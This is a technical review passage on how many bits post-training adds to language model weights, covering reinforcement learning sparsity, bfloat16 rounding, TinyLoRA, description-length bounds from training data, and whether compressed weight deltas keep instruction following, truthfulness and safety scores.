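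## Does reinforcement learning leave a smaller change?

Most of the models in these compression experiments learned mainly by imitating examples. Even the R1-distilled models learned by copying R1's solutions. Developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, for much of post-training. If reinforcement learning changes the weights less than imitation does, the argument from compression might apply to it more strongly.

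### Most of the stored weights stay the same

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the published weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. The models' developers had used seven different algorithms. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged to within 0.00001, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

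One of the ten was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 8,000 steps. After training, 86% of its weights were unchanged. But the model has 671 billion weights, so the remaining 14% is about 94 billion.

These sparse changes have nearly full rank: the deltas of four models averaged more than 99% of the highest possible rank. A sparse matrix can still have full rank. For example, if training changes one entry in each row and column of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it changes 0.02% of the entries, and the delta has rank 4,096. Rank also counts every singular value above zero, however small. Rounding each entry when the weights are saved is enough to push a low-rank change to nearly full rank, so this result doesn't show that behaviour depends on every direction in the delta.

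Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the same starting points, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With DPO, the new model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 for the original run. With PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps, it scored 72.2 on MATH-500, compared with 69.8. The other weights didn't have to change, although it took a full run to identify them.

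The repeated runs also ended with nearly the same weights as the originals. More than 90% of the weights matched within 0.00001, and all of them matched within 0.0001. The second figure is weak evidence, because many weights would match that closely without having moved at all. At a learning rate of one millionth, which is typical of reinforcement learning, a weight has to move in the same direction for about 100 steps to change by 0.0001.

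Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the sparsity depends mostly on how closely the training text resembles what the model already writes. Reinforcement learning itself may therefore not be the cause. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 7B to imitate its own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

### Updates too small to register

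Another explanation is that most weights do change, but by too little to show up in 16-bit storage. The usual format, bfloat16, keeps only about two or three significant digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32, neighbouring values are 0.000122 apart, so the next value above 0.02002 is 0.02014. If a training step adds 0.000003 to a weight stored as 0.02002, the result rounds back to 0.02002. The program normally also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where such steps add up. After 21 steps in the same direction, the 16-bit value changes to 0.02014.

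Real updates are about this small. According to *AuroraRL* (2026), most weights in Qwen3 8B lie between 0.001 and 0.1, while most single-step updates lie between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values did not change. They attribute this to low learning rates. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at higher rates (above about 0.000005 in their runs), whereas supervised fine-tuning typically uses larger ones.

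The share of weights that register a change therefore depends on the format in which they are stored. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SparseRL-Sync* during training of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. An average training step changed 99.5% of the weights at 32 bits, 2.4% in a 16-bit format with finer precision than bfloat16, 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% at eight bits.

More of the changes become visible over a whole run. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the changed weights again with a test suited to bfloat16. They point out that the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 treats a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged, although bfloat16 has more than 100 values in between. In their count, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The lowest figures for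 reinforcement learning came from a model with 1.5 billion weights after unusually long training on varied tasks.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reported that sparsity also largely disappears when the weights stay at 32 bits, a finding cited by Zhu and colleagues and by Miahi and Belilovsky.

Zhu and colleagues note that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-bit copy preserves small updates. A weight near 0.02 that moves by 0.000001 in the same direction at each of 1,000 training steps travels 0.001, or about eight times the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values. If the direction is random each time, the weight typically ends up 0.00003 from where it began, about half the distance needed to change its bfloat16 value. So if a weight looks unchanged after a long run, training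 probably never pushed it consistently in either direction.

Sparsity doesn't necessarily make a delta easy to compress. BitDelta can't store a zero, so if only 14% of the entries changed, it loses at least 86% of the delta's squared size. Listing the changed positions avoids this, but takes about 0.58 bits per model weight if the positions follow no pattern. For R1-Zero, that is 49 gigabytes, not including the new values.

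### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues examined five models trained from the same R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B model with different data and algorithms. In the layer they describe in detail, they compared which weights had changed in each pair of models. On average, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either model changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns. Something in the starting model therefore influences which weights change.

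One proposal is that reinforcement learning avoids "principal weights", the weights whose entries are largest in a low-rank approximation of each of the starting model's matrices. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these weights than chance would predict, and more of the weights closest to zero. However, rounding would produce much the same pattern, because bfloat16 has finer steps near zero, so the same small update is more likely to change the stored value there.

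A training experiment gives better evidence. Zhu and colleagues froze the large principal weights and trained the rest, which made up about 70% of the model. The run closely followed ordinary training and reached similar accuracy. When they trained only the most principal half of the weights, the model learned much more slowly. Rounding may have contributed here too, since a large weight has to accumulate more change before its stored value moves.

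They also rearranged parts of two layers in ways that left the model's output unchanged, then trained it again. In those two layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. So where the changes occur depends on how the weights are arranged, not just on what the model computes. But rearranging a layer also moves its large and small weights to new positions, so the experiment can't separate a preference for certain directions from the effect of rounding.

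The paper's most useful comparison for the argument from compression is between two models built on Qwen3 14B. One learned mathematics by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning, and they reached similar performance. Supervised fine-tuning left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.3% unchanged. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

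### One bit of reward per attempt

Thinking Machines Lab gives a different reason to expect a small change. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, each attempt, called an episode, either passes or fails. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail reward carries one bit of information per episode when the pass rate is 50% and less otherwise, such as 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 90%. A run of 100,000 episodes therefore supplies at most 100,000 bits of reward information, or 12.5 kilobytes. Supervised fine-tuning has a target for every token, and the lab estimates that typical text carries about one bit per token.

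The lab's runs on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most 320,000 bits of reward. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about three million trainable parameters, which should be more than enough to store that information. As the lab expected, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on both GSM8K and MATH. The lab chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its math, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

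By the same count, R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits of reward from 5.3 million episodes. Training changed 94 billion of its weights, or nearly 18,000 for every bit. Most of the detail in the weight change must therefore come from something other than the reward.

The proof behind the count shows where. In policy-gradient methods, the standard kind for language models, the update from one episode is a product:

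$$G = A \cdot \nabla \log p(\tau)$$

Here τ is the text the model wrote, and the gradient ∇ log p(τ) gives the weight change that would make that text more likely. A measures how much better or worse the text scored than expected. Only A depends on the reward, so the update can't carry more information about what earns a reward than A does.

The bound doesn't cover the gradient, which depends on both the problem and the model's answer. If a run on chemistry problems and a run on mathematics problems happened to produce the same sequence of pass/fail reward bits, they would still end with different weights.

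The model also learns from its own samples. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the rewards for those attempts carry only about 11 bits of information. But the successful attempt that the reward selects may contain thousands of tokens generated by the model, and training makes all of them more likely. Later attempts come from the updated model, which may find solutions that the original almost never would.

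*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that people use such bit counts to argue that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviours the base model already has, which makes the method's success puzzling. The count doesn't support that conclusion, because a limit on the information in the rewards doesn't limit how much the model's behaviour can change. Thinking Machines Lab also says that its figure is an upper bound, and that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more from each episode. A model that never succeeds gets no information from the reward.

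### Training 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how little a model has to store. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W by recombining a few of its own strongest singular directions:

$$\Delta = U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u)\,V^\top$$

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, and the P_i are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v_i, which many weight matrices can share. In the smallest version, the whole model shares one trained number.

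Qwen2.5 7B Instruct improved from 76% to 91% on GSM8K when only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, were trained. Training 120 numbers raised the score to 95%. The training used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to each problem and favours the better ones. The run made three passes over the 7,500 training problems, with four attempts per problem in each pass. At most one bit of reward per attempt gives up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 numbers can hold only 208.

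The size of the gain is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, a figure from another group's evaluation. Their 13-number model from a separate run on harder problems scored 91.8%, a gain of less than four points over that baseline instead of 15. GSM8K scores can depend on the prompt and on how a program extracts the final answer, so part of the larger gain may have come from learning the expected format.

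Results on harder problems are more informative. The next table shows average scores on six mathematics tests, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The starting scores and the full-training scores come from the other group.

| Starting model | Numbers trained | Start | TinyLoRA or LoRA-XS | Full training | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
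| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 252 | 32.7 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 392 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

LoRA-XS is a method related to TinyLoRA that trains slightly more parameters. The Instruct models had already gone through post-training, so their rows show how small a change can improve a finished assistant, but not how small a change can produce one. Qwen2.5-Math 7B had no instruction training, and 196 trained parameters recovered much less of its gain.

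Supervised fine-tuning did far worse at these sizes. On GSM8K it reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They argue that supervised fine-tuning forces the model to store every detail of the example solutions, while reinforcement learning uses a reward to separate relevant details from irrelevant ones. But the supervised run used solutions the model hadn't written. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning also leaves a sparse change when a model learns from its own answers, so the difference may come from who wrote the training text. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might change the result.

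The result also depends on the starting model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen needs about a tenth as many numbers as Llama for the same performance. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, so a few numbers could be enough to recover solutions it had partly memorized. They also suggest that the model already has the knowledge and mainly learns to write longer answers, which often helps in mathematics. All their experiments are in mathematics, and they say the finding may not extend to science or creative writing.

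*How Low Can You Go* (2026) runs TinyLoRA with GRPO again and compares it with larger adapters, covering sizes from one trained value to tens of millions. Morris and colleagues had tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best. The newer experiment instead sets TinyLoRA's learning rate by a rule, so that each training step changes the weights by about the same amount however many values are trained.

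It is less certain whether such small updates would be enough for a large training run. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of the performance of full training, and they expect that a handful could be enough for many tasks in trillion-parameter models. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's training. In the lab's larger test, which trained Qwen3 8B on a big set of harder mathematics problems, LoRA and full fine-tuning improved almost identically. That test limited answers to 8,192 tokens, which the lab says reduced performance compared with allowing longer reasoning.

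## How many bits does post-training add?

The 13 numbers that TinyLoRA trained take up 208 bits. BitDelta's 1.24-gigabyte file for Llama 2 7B Chat is about 10 billion bits. Each figure is the size of one file that works. The amount of information post-training added depends on the shortest file that would work, and there is no general method for finding that file.

### File size as an upper bound

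If a file of n bits and a short decoding program can turn the base model into the fine-tuned one, the description length is at most n plus the length of the program, so a small file shows that few bits are enough. The description length could be far less than this bound, so a large file doesn't show that many bits are necessary. For example, ordinary compression software can't shrink a file of the first billion binary digits of π, but a program of a few hundred bytes can print them all.

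Random dropping gives a smaller file than BitDelta. At a drop rate of 99%, one entry in a hundred remains, and storing those entries at 16 bits each takes 0.16 bits per weight. Listing their positions would take another 0.08 bits per weight, but DARE chooses entries at random, regardless of their values, so the file can instead store the seed that regenerates the choices, which takes perhaps 64 bits in total. A seed can't replace the list when pruning keeps the largest entries, because their positions depend on the delta.

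Yu and colleagues found that WizardMath 70B still did well at this drop rate. At 0.16 bits per weight, the thinned delta for a model with 70 billion weights would take up 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 8.95 gigabytes for BitDelta's Llama 2 70B file. A 7B model's thinned delta would need only about 1 billion bits, but WizardMath 7B kept just half of its gain at that drop rate, even with a tuned rescaling factor.

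### The bound from training data

Training is a computation. If an engineer starts from the same base weights and runs the same code on the same examples with the same random seed, the result is the same delta, provided the hardware repeats the arithmetic exactly. So

$$\text{description length of } \Delta \;\le\; \text{bits in the data} + \text{bits in the code} + \text{bits in the seed}$$

The code and the seed are usually tiny, which leaves the data. This bound covers the exact delta, with nothing lost.

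The data can also be compressed, and a language model is good at this. If the model gives the next token a probability p, arithmetic coding can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine this with training. Alice has a set of questions and answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both start with the same model and the same training code. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it. Bob decodes it, both train their copies on it, and they move on to the next. By the end, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice, although she never sent any weights. The encoded answers get shorter as the model learns to predict them.

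Some of that message is detail that doesn't help with new questions. Donoway and colleagues subtract it to get what they call the excess description length:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

Here p_{i−1} is the model's prediction before it trains on example i, and L_test is the average number of bits the finished model needs to encode an answer it wasn't trained on. Suppose Alice sends 1,000 answers in 60,000 bits, and the finished model needs 50 bits for each new answer. At that rate, 1,000 answers would take 50,000 bits, so the model has absorbed the excess 10,000 bits as information that helps it predict. If the answers are random, the excess is close to zero even if the model memorizes them all, because what it memorized doesn't help it predict answers to new questions.

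*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) does a similar subtraction, but uses the finished model's code length for the training data instead of for new data. It proves that the remainder is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. Both papers assume the receiver already has the inputs, so a full count for a chat model must also include the prompts.

### The count for Llama 2 Chat

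Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) gives enough detail for a rough count of the bits. Meta used 27,540 supervised examples and collected 1,418,091 comparisons, in which a person wrote a prompt and chose between two answers. It added about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets. The next table assumes two bits per token after compression, twice Thinking Machines Lab's estimate for typical text.

| Data | Examples | Tokens | Bits after compression |
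|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 27,540 | about 7 million | 15 million |
| Meta's comparisons | 1.42 million | 1.46 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Public comparisons | 1.5 million | 0.9 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Judgements in Meta's comparisons | 1.42 million | – | 4.3 million |

The token count for supervised examples is a guess based on the average length of prompts and answers in Meta's comparisons. In each comparison, a person picked the better of two answers and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. Each judgement therefore contains at most three bits, so all the preferences Meta collected would fit in about half a megabyte.

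The total is roughly 4.7 billion bits, about half the size of BitDelta's file for the 7B model. Without compression, the same text would take 15 bits per token, or 35 billion bits, which would be a worse bound than BitDelta's. The data bound is more useful for larger models because it doesn't grow with the number of weights. For Llama 2 70B Chat, BitDelta's file is 72 billion bits, about 15 times the size of the compressed data.

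Models wrote most of the text in Meta's comparisons. A program that reran every round of training could regenerate their answers from a random seed, so it would need to store only what people wrote. At 3.9 turns per dialogue and 31 tokens per prompt, the human-written text comes to about 170 million tokens, or 0.35 billion bits instead of 2.9 billion.

In some rounds, Meta generated several answers to each prompt using only the 70B model, picked the best one with a reward model (the scoring model in RLHF), and fine-tuned both the 70B model and the smaller chat models on the selected answers. The base weights of Llama 2 7B are therefore not enough to reproduce Llama 2 7B Chat from the human data. A program would also need the 138 gigabytes of the 70B base model, or a copy of the answers, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Some of what the 7B chat model learned in post-training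 may have come from the larger model's pretraining.

The bound is much weaker for recent models. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, was post-trained on 37.5 billion tokens, and the Olmo3 family on 45 billion, less than 1% of the tokens used in each model's pretraining. But at two bits per token, SmolLM3's post-training data come to 75 billion bits, while its complete delta at 16 bits per weight takes up only about 48 billion. The data bound for SmolLM3 is therefore looser than the limit already set by the model's size.

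### Computation, sampling and reward models

Something with a short description can still take an enormous amount of computation to produce. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and together with a simple search program they determine the best move in every position. A perfect player therefore takes only slightly more bits to describe than the rules do, although no computer could finish the search.

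*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a code for the training data that also yields the final weights. Decoding it means training the model again, which takes about 6ND operations for N weights and D tokens, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ for seven billion weights and a billion tokens. Decoding BitDelta's file, by contrast, takes little more than one addition per weight. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* therefore proposes measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing power, for whom the result of a long computation can be new.

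Reinforcement learning makes this gap especially wide. The model writes millions of attempts, but a seed is enough to regenerate them all, so the data bound includes only the problems, their answers, the code and the seed. It adds no bits for a problem-solving method the model found while sampling. If the random numbers came from physical noise instead of a seed, a full record would have to include every sampled token, which would add billions of bits even though the resulting model might behave the same.

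A reward model adds nothing to the bound either, since a program can rebuild it from the comparisons and the model it started from. It can still contain a lot of information. Meta started Llama 2 Chat's two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge. In the final stage of the chat model's training, the reward models scored one answer per prompt, with 512 prompts in each of 200 to 400 rounds. At 16 bits per score, the scores total at most 3.3 million bits. As with pass-or-fail rewards, this total doesn't limit how far the model's behaviour can change.

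### One bit per weight, for scale

Most of the 16 bits in each of a model's weights are unnecessary, so one bit per weight is a larger addition than it sounds. Liu and colleagues compressed all the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat with standard methods and compared the results with a one-bit delta on an uncompressed base.

| Compressed part | Bits per weight | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
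| Nothing | 16 | 45.32 | 22.74 | 6.56 |
| Whole model | 8 | 45.02 | 22.29 | 6.28 |
| Whole model | 4 | 44.92 | 19.48 | 5.90 |
| Whole model | 2 | 43.69 | 10.77 | 5.37 |
| Delta only | 1 | 44.95 | 20.24 | 6.47 |

The whole model, including everything it learned in pretraining and post-training, still works fairly well at four bits per weight. A one-bit delta is a quarter of that size. The size of the delta file must come mostly from the compression method, since it is implausible that post-training supplied a quarter of what the model knows.

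Another yardstick is how many bits a weight can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, so they knew that these five facts contained about 47 bits per person. The models stored about two bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one after 100. Rounding the trained weights to eight bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to four bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

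In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random sequences of 64 tokens instead of English sentences. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried exactly 11 bits. They measured memorization by how many bits the trained model saved in encoding its training data. As they added sequences, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on capacity because training may not find the best way to store the data.

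*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of two to four bits per weight. The range is uncertain, because *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the random-data procedure with its own small models and found about 0.8 bits per weight.

At two bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights can store 14 billion bits of facts, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. BitDelta's signs for Llama 2 7B take up 6.5 billion bits, nearly half that amount. Compressing a delta to one bit per weight therefore can't show that fine-tuning added little, because that many bits could still hold a large amount of knowledge.

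### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who presented their paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, drop the delta altogether. They ask how long a program has to be to do a particular task well. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

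Conditional task complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the same quantity, except that the program can use a model's weights θ without their counting toward its length. For example, a program that solves 90% of school arithmetic problems on its own would presumably be very long, because it has to handle English sentences, plan the steps and calculate. A program that can call a language model may need only a few lines. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task.

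In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many tasks of practical interest are complex on their own but simple given a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length, but they don't say how short a program or how high a score would count.

No procedure can compute the shortest program length in general, so the researchers built many programs and kept the best. Some contain a compressed prompt with a few solved examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. Others contain compressed training data and fine-tune the model when they run, decoding each batch much as Bob does. The rest contain the trained weights of a LoRA adapter or a full set of fine-tuned weights. The length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

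Prompts did best at the shortest lengths, training data in the middle and adapters at the longest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo3 on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case. The table shows some results for the models before post-training. Translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

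| Model | Task | Program length (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | Translation | 3,992 | 34.43 |
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo3 7B | IFEval | 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | 50 billion | 58.4% |

Without adaptation, none of the three models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K, and Olmo3 7B scored 22.63 on translation. A program of 4,358 bits is 545 bytes, about as long as a short paragraph. The prompting methods use a script that takes up 3,704 bits, so if this program uses one of those methods, its compressed prompt takes up only about 650 bits. A program nearly 300 times longer scored six points higher. On IFEval, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reported that all three models peaked at only slightly above 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

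SmolLM3's program is exceptionally long, at 50 billion bits, almost certainly because it contains a complete set of fine-tuned weights. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up 48 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained those weights on a dataset whose compressed size they put at 30 million bits. A program that repeated the training from the compressed data would produce the same weights and be more than 1,000 times shorter. Their data-based programs didn't score as high as the full set of weights, perhaps because they used higher learning rates.

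### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran their programs on randomly initialized and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B. With random weights, no program got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, which required a program of 5 million bits. In the post-trained models, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits improved scores little.

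Post-training therefore put into the weights what a program previously had to supply. If the measured lengths are close to the shortest possible, it added about 5 million bits for school arithmetic in Olmo3 7B. A one-bit delta for the same model would be about 1,400 times larger.

Part of the drop may simply reflect earlier training on the tested tasks. Both models' post-training data included problems drawn from GSM8K's training set and instructions of the kind IFEval uses, so a program had less to add. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the comparison on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The pretrained versions they used also appear to come from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3 then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began, and some of the improvement may come from that training.

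In their conference summary, Vergara-Browne and colleagues present the short programs as support for the intuition that post-training "does not add much new information". That fits the scores the pretrained models could reach, but post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8% and its best IFEval score from 49.6% to 70.5%. None of the programs they tried on the pretrained model reached those higher scores, so the experiments don't show how many bits the extra 20 points or so would take.

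### The criticism of BitDelta

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that BitDelta's one bit per weight "understate[s]" the amount of information that fine-tuning adds, but in their own example it is an overestimate. Their largest dataset takes up 30 million bits, and their smallest model has 3 billion weights. A one-bit delta for that model would take up 3 billion bits, 100 times as many as the dataset. The extra bits aren't added information, because the data are enough to rebuild the delta.

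The correction helps the argument from compression, because it puts the bound for a single task far below one bit per weight. It also makes BitDelta unnecessary to the argument, since the low figure comes from the size of the dataset and would hold even if nobody had managed to compress the delta.

### Limits of the measurements

All these program lengths are upper bounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining training data with a few trained numbers, but the programs got no shorter. They can't tell whether their programs are close to the shortest possible or the idea just didn't work. They also have no estimate of how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model, so they can't calculate how much information the model contains about a task.

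Program length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a program of 10 million bits but not for one of 4,358 bits. A system without ready-made libraries for running language models would need a much longer script.

The most important limitation for chat models is that each program serves only one task. A program that makes Olmo3 good at arithmetic can leave it unable to hold a conversation or refuse a dangerous request without affecting its arithmetic score. Post-training has to produce all of these behaviours in one set of weights. If an assistant needed 1,000 separate skills at 5 million bits each, the total could reach 5 billion bits, close to one bit per weight for a 7B model. If the skills shared most of their content, the total could be far smaller. Measuring one task at a time doesn't show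 how much the skills overlap.

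## Does the compressed model keep the aligned behaviour?

A compressed delta can preserve some of an assistant's behaviours and lose others. Most compression studies measure performance on mathematics, programming and knowledge. Far fewer test whether the model still follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and answers honestly, which is mainly what developers want from alignment training.

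### Instruction following and coding in one model

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing two general assistants on several skills each. The tests included IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems.

On IFEval, the base version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 34.57, the fine-tuned version scored 82.23, and a version that kept only the signs of the weight changes scored 67.76. The sign-only version kept 70% of the gain from fine-tuning. On LiveCodeBench, the three scores were 10.00, 30.40 and 10.69, so it kept only 3%. The table gives the share of the gain kept by both assistants under several compression methods.

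| Method | Ratio | 4B: IFEval | 4B: MMLU-Pro | 4B: LiveCodeBench | 30B: IFEval | 30B: MMLU-Pro | 30B: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 1/16 | 70% | 66% | 3% | 74% | 37% | −10% |
| Truncation | 1/16 | 49% | 57% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 11% |
| Truncation | 1/8 | 86% | 80% | 30% | 84% | 70% | 26% |
| Largest entries | 1/8 | 78% | 77% | 18% | 80% | 55% | 25% |
| Delta-CoMe | 1/8 | 96% | 96% | 64% | 98% | 88% | 67% |
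| D-QRELO | 1/8 | 93% | 99% | 73% | 101% | 111% | 77% |

Every method kept more of the gain in instruction following than of the gain in coding, so the pattern isn't peculiar to signs.

One explanation is that instruction following takes less information to store, which would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis that alignment training mostly selects a format. But the program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured don't support this explanation. Their best IFEval program for Olmo3 7B was five times as long as their best program for school arithmetic. Those lengths are only upper bounds, however, and the team didn't measure coding.

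Another explanation is that small errors add up over a long answer. A contest solution has to pass every test, so one wrong line can make it fail, whereas an answer to an IFEval prompt can be clumsy or even wrong and still pass if it obeys the stated rule.

Results for the R1-distilled Qwen 14B model favour this second explanation. With only the signs of its delta, the model scored 20.95 on MATH, while its base scored 64.15. On HumanEval, which asks for short functions, it scored 73.8, slightly above the base's 72.6. The compressed model lost the ability to finish long solutions that its base could often complete. If compression had only removed what fine-tuning added, the MATH score should not have fallen below the base's.

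The signs probably weren't the problem either, because the same model did far better on MATH-500 in Xiong and colleagues' tests, which apparently used tuned scales. Tuning so few numbers can't have restored lost mathematical ability. Very low scores after compression, including the 3% for coding, may therefore reflect a badly adjusted model more than lost information.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by feeding the compressed model the uncompressed model's answers, token by token, and counting how often it would choose the same next token. If the two models agreed equally often on code and on instructions, the length of the answers would explain the gap. Lower agreement on code would mean coding depends on finer detail in the delta. Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

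### The opposite pattern in older chat models

Yang and colleagues compressed the deltas of specialist and chat models to 1/32 of their size, and the chat models lost more. The next table shows how much each model retained. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4o picks the better of two open-ended answers, one from the model being tested and one from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Fine-tuned model | Test | Random dropping | Truncation | ImPart |
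|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 13B | HumanEval | 80% | 91% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | IFEval | 39% | 48% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | AlpacaEval | 9% | 44% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | IFEval | −33% | 29% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | AlpacaEval | 2% | 36% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | IFEval | 51% | 48% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval | 55% | 53% | 58% |

WizardCoder and the chat models were trained differently, so comparing them isolates the effect of the skill less cleanly than the Qwen3 results do. The comparison still rules out a general claim that instruction following survives compression better than coding. Answer length could also explain part of this table, since HumanEval problems need only a short function.

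Random dropping made the compressed models repeat themselves, which especially hurt their AlpacaEval scores. Yang and colleagues say IFEval scores suffered less because IFEval grades answers by fixed rules. The compressed Llama 2 13B Chat kept 39% of its gain on one test of chat ability and 9% on the other.

IFEval also doesn't measure a model's values. A model could write an abusive message entirely in lower case and pass a test that asks for lower case. A fixed rule can also miss differences in how well a model follows instructions that matter to a user. A strict checker would fail both slogans that Liu and colleagues got from Zephyr 7B, because even the one produced with tuned scales was one word over the limit. But GPT-4 rated that slogan twice as high as the one produced with untuned scales.

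### Truthfulness and safety benchmarks

BitDelta kept most of the TruthfulQA gain from fine-tuning once its scales were tuned. TruthfulQA is the usual proxy for honesty in this field, but a model that avoids common misconceptions might still mislead a user.

*Delta-CoMe* evaluates its compressed chat models on TruthfulQA and SafetyBench, and scores both by whether the model chooses the correct option. A model can choose the safe option from a list and still comply with a dangerous request.

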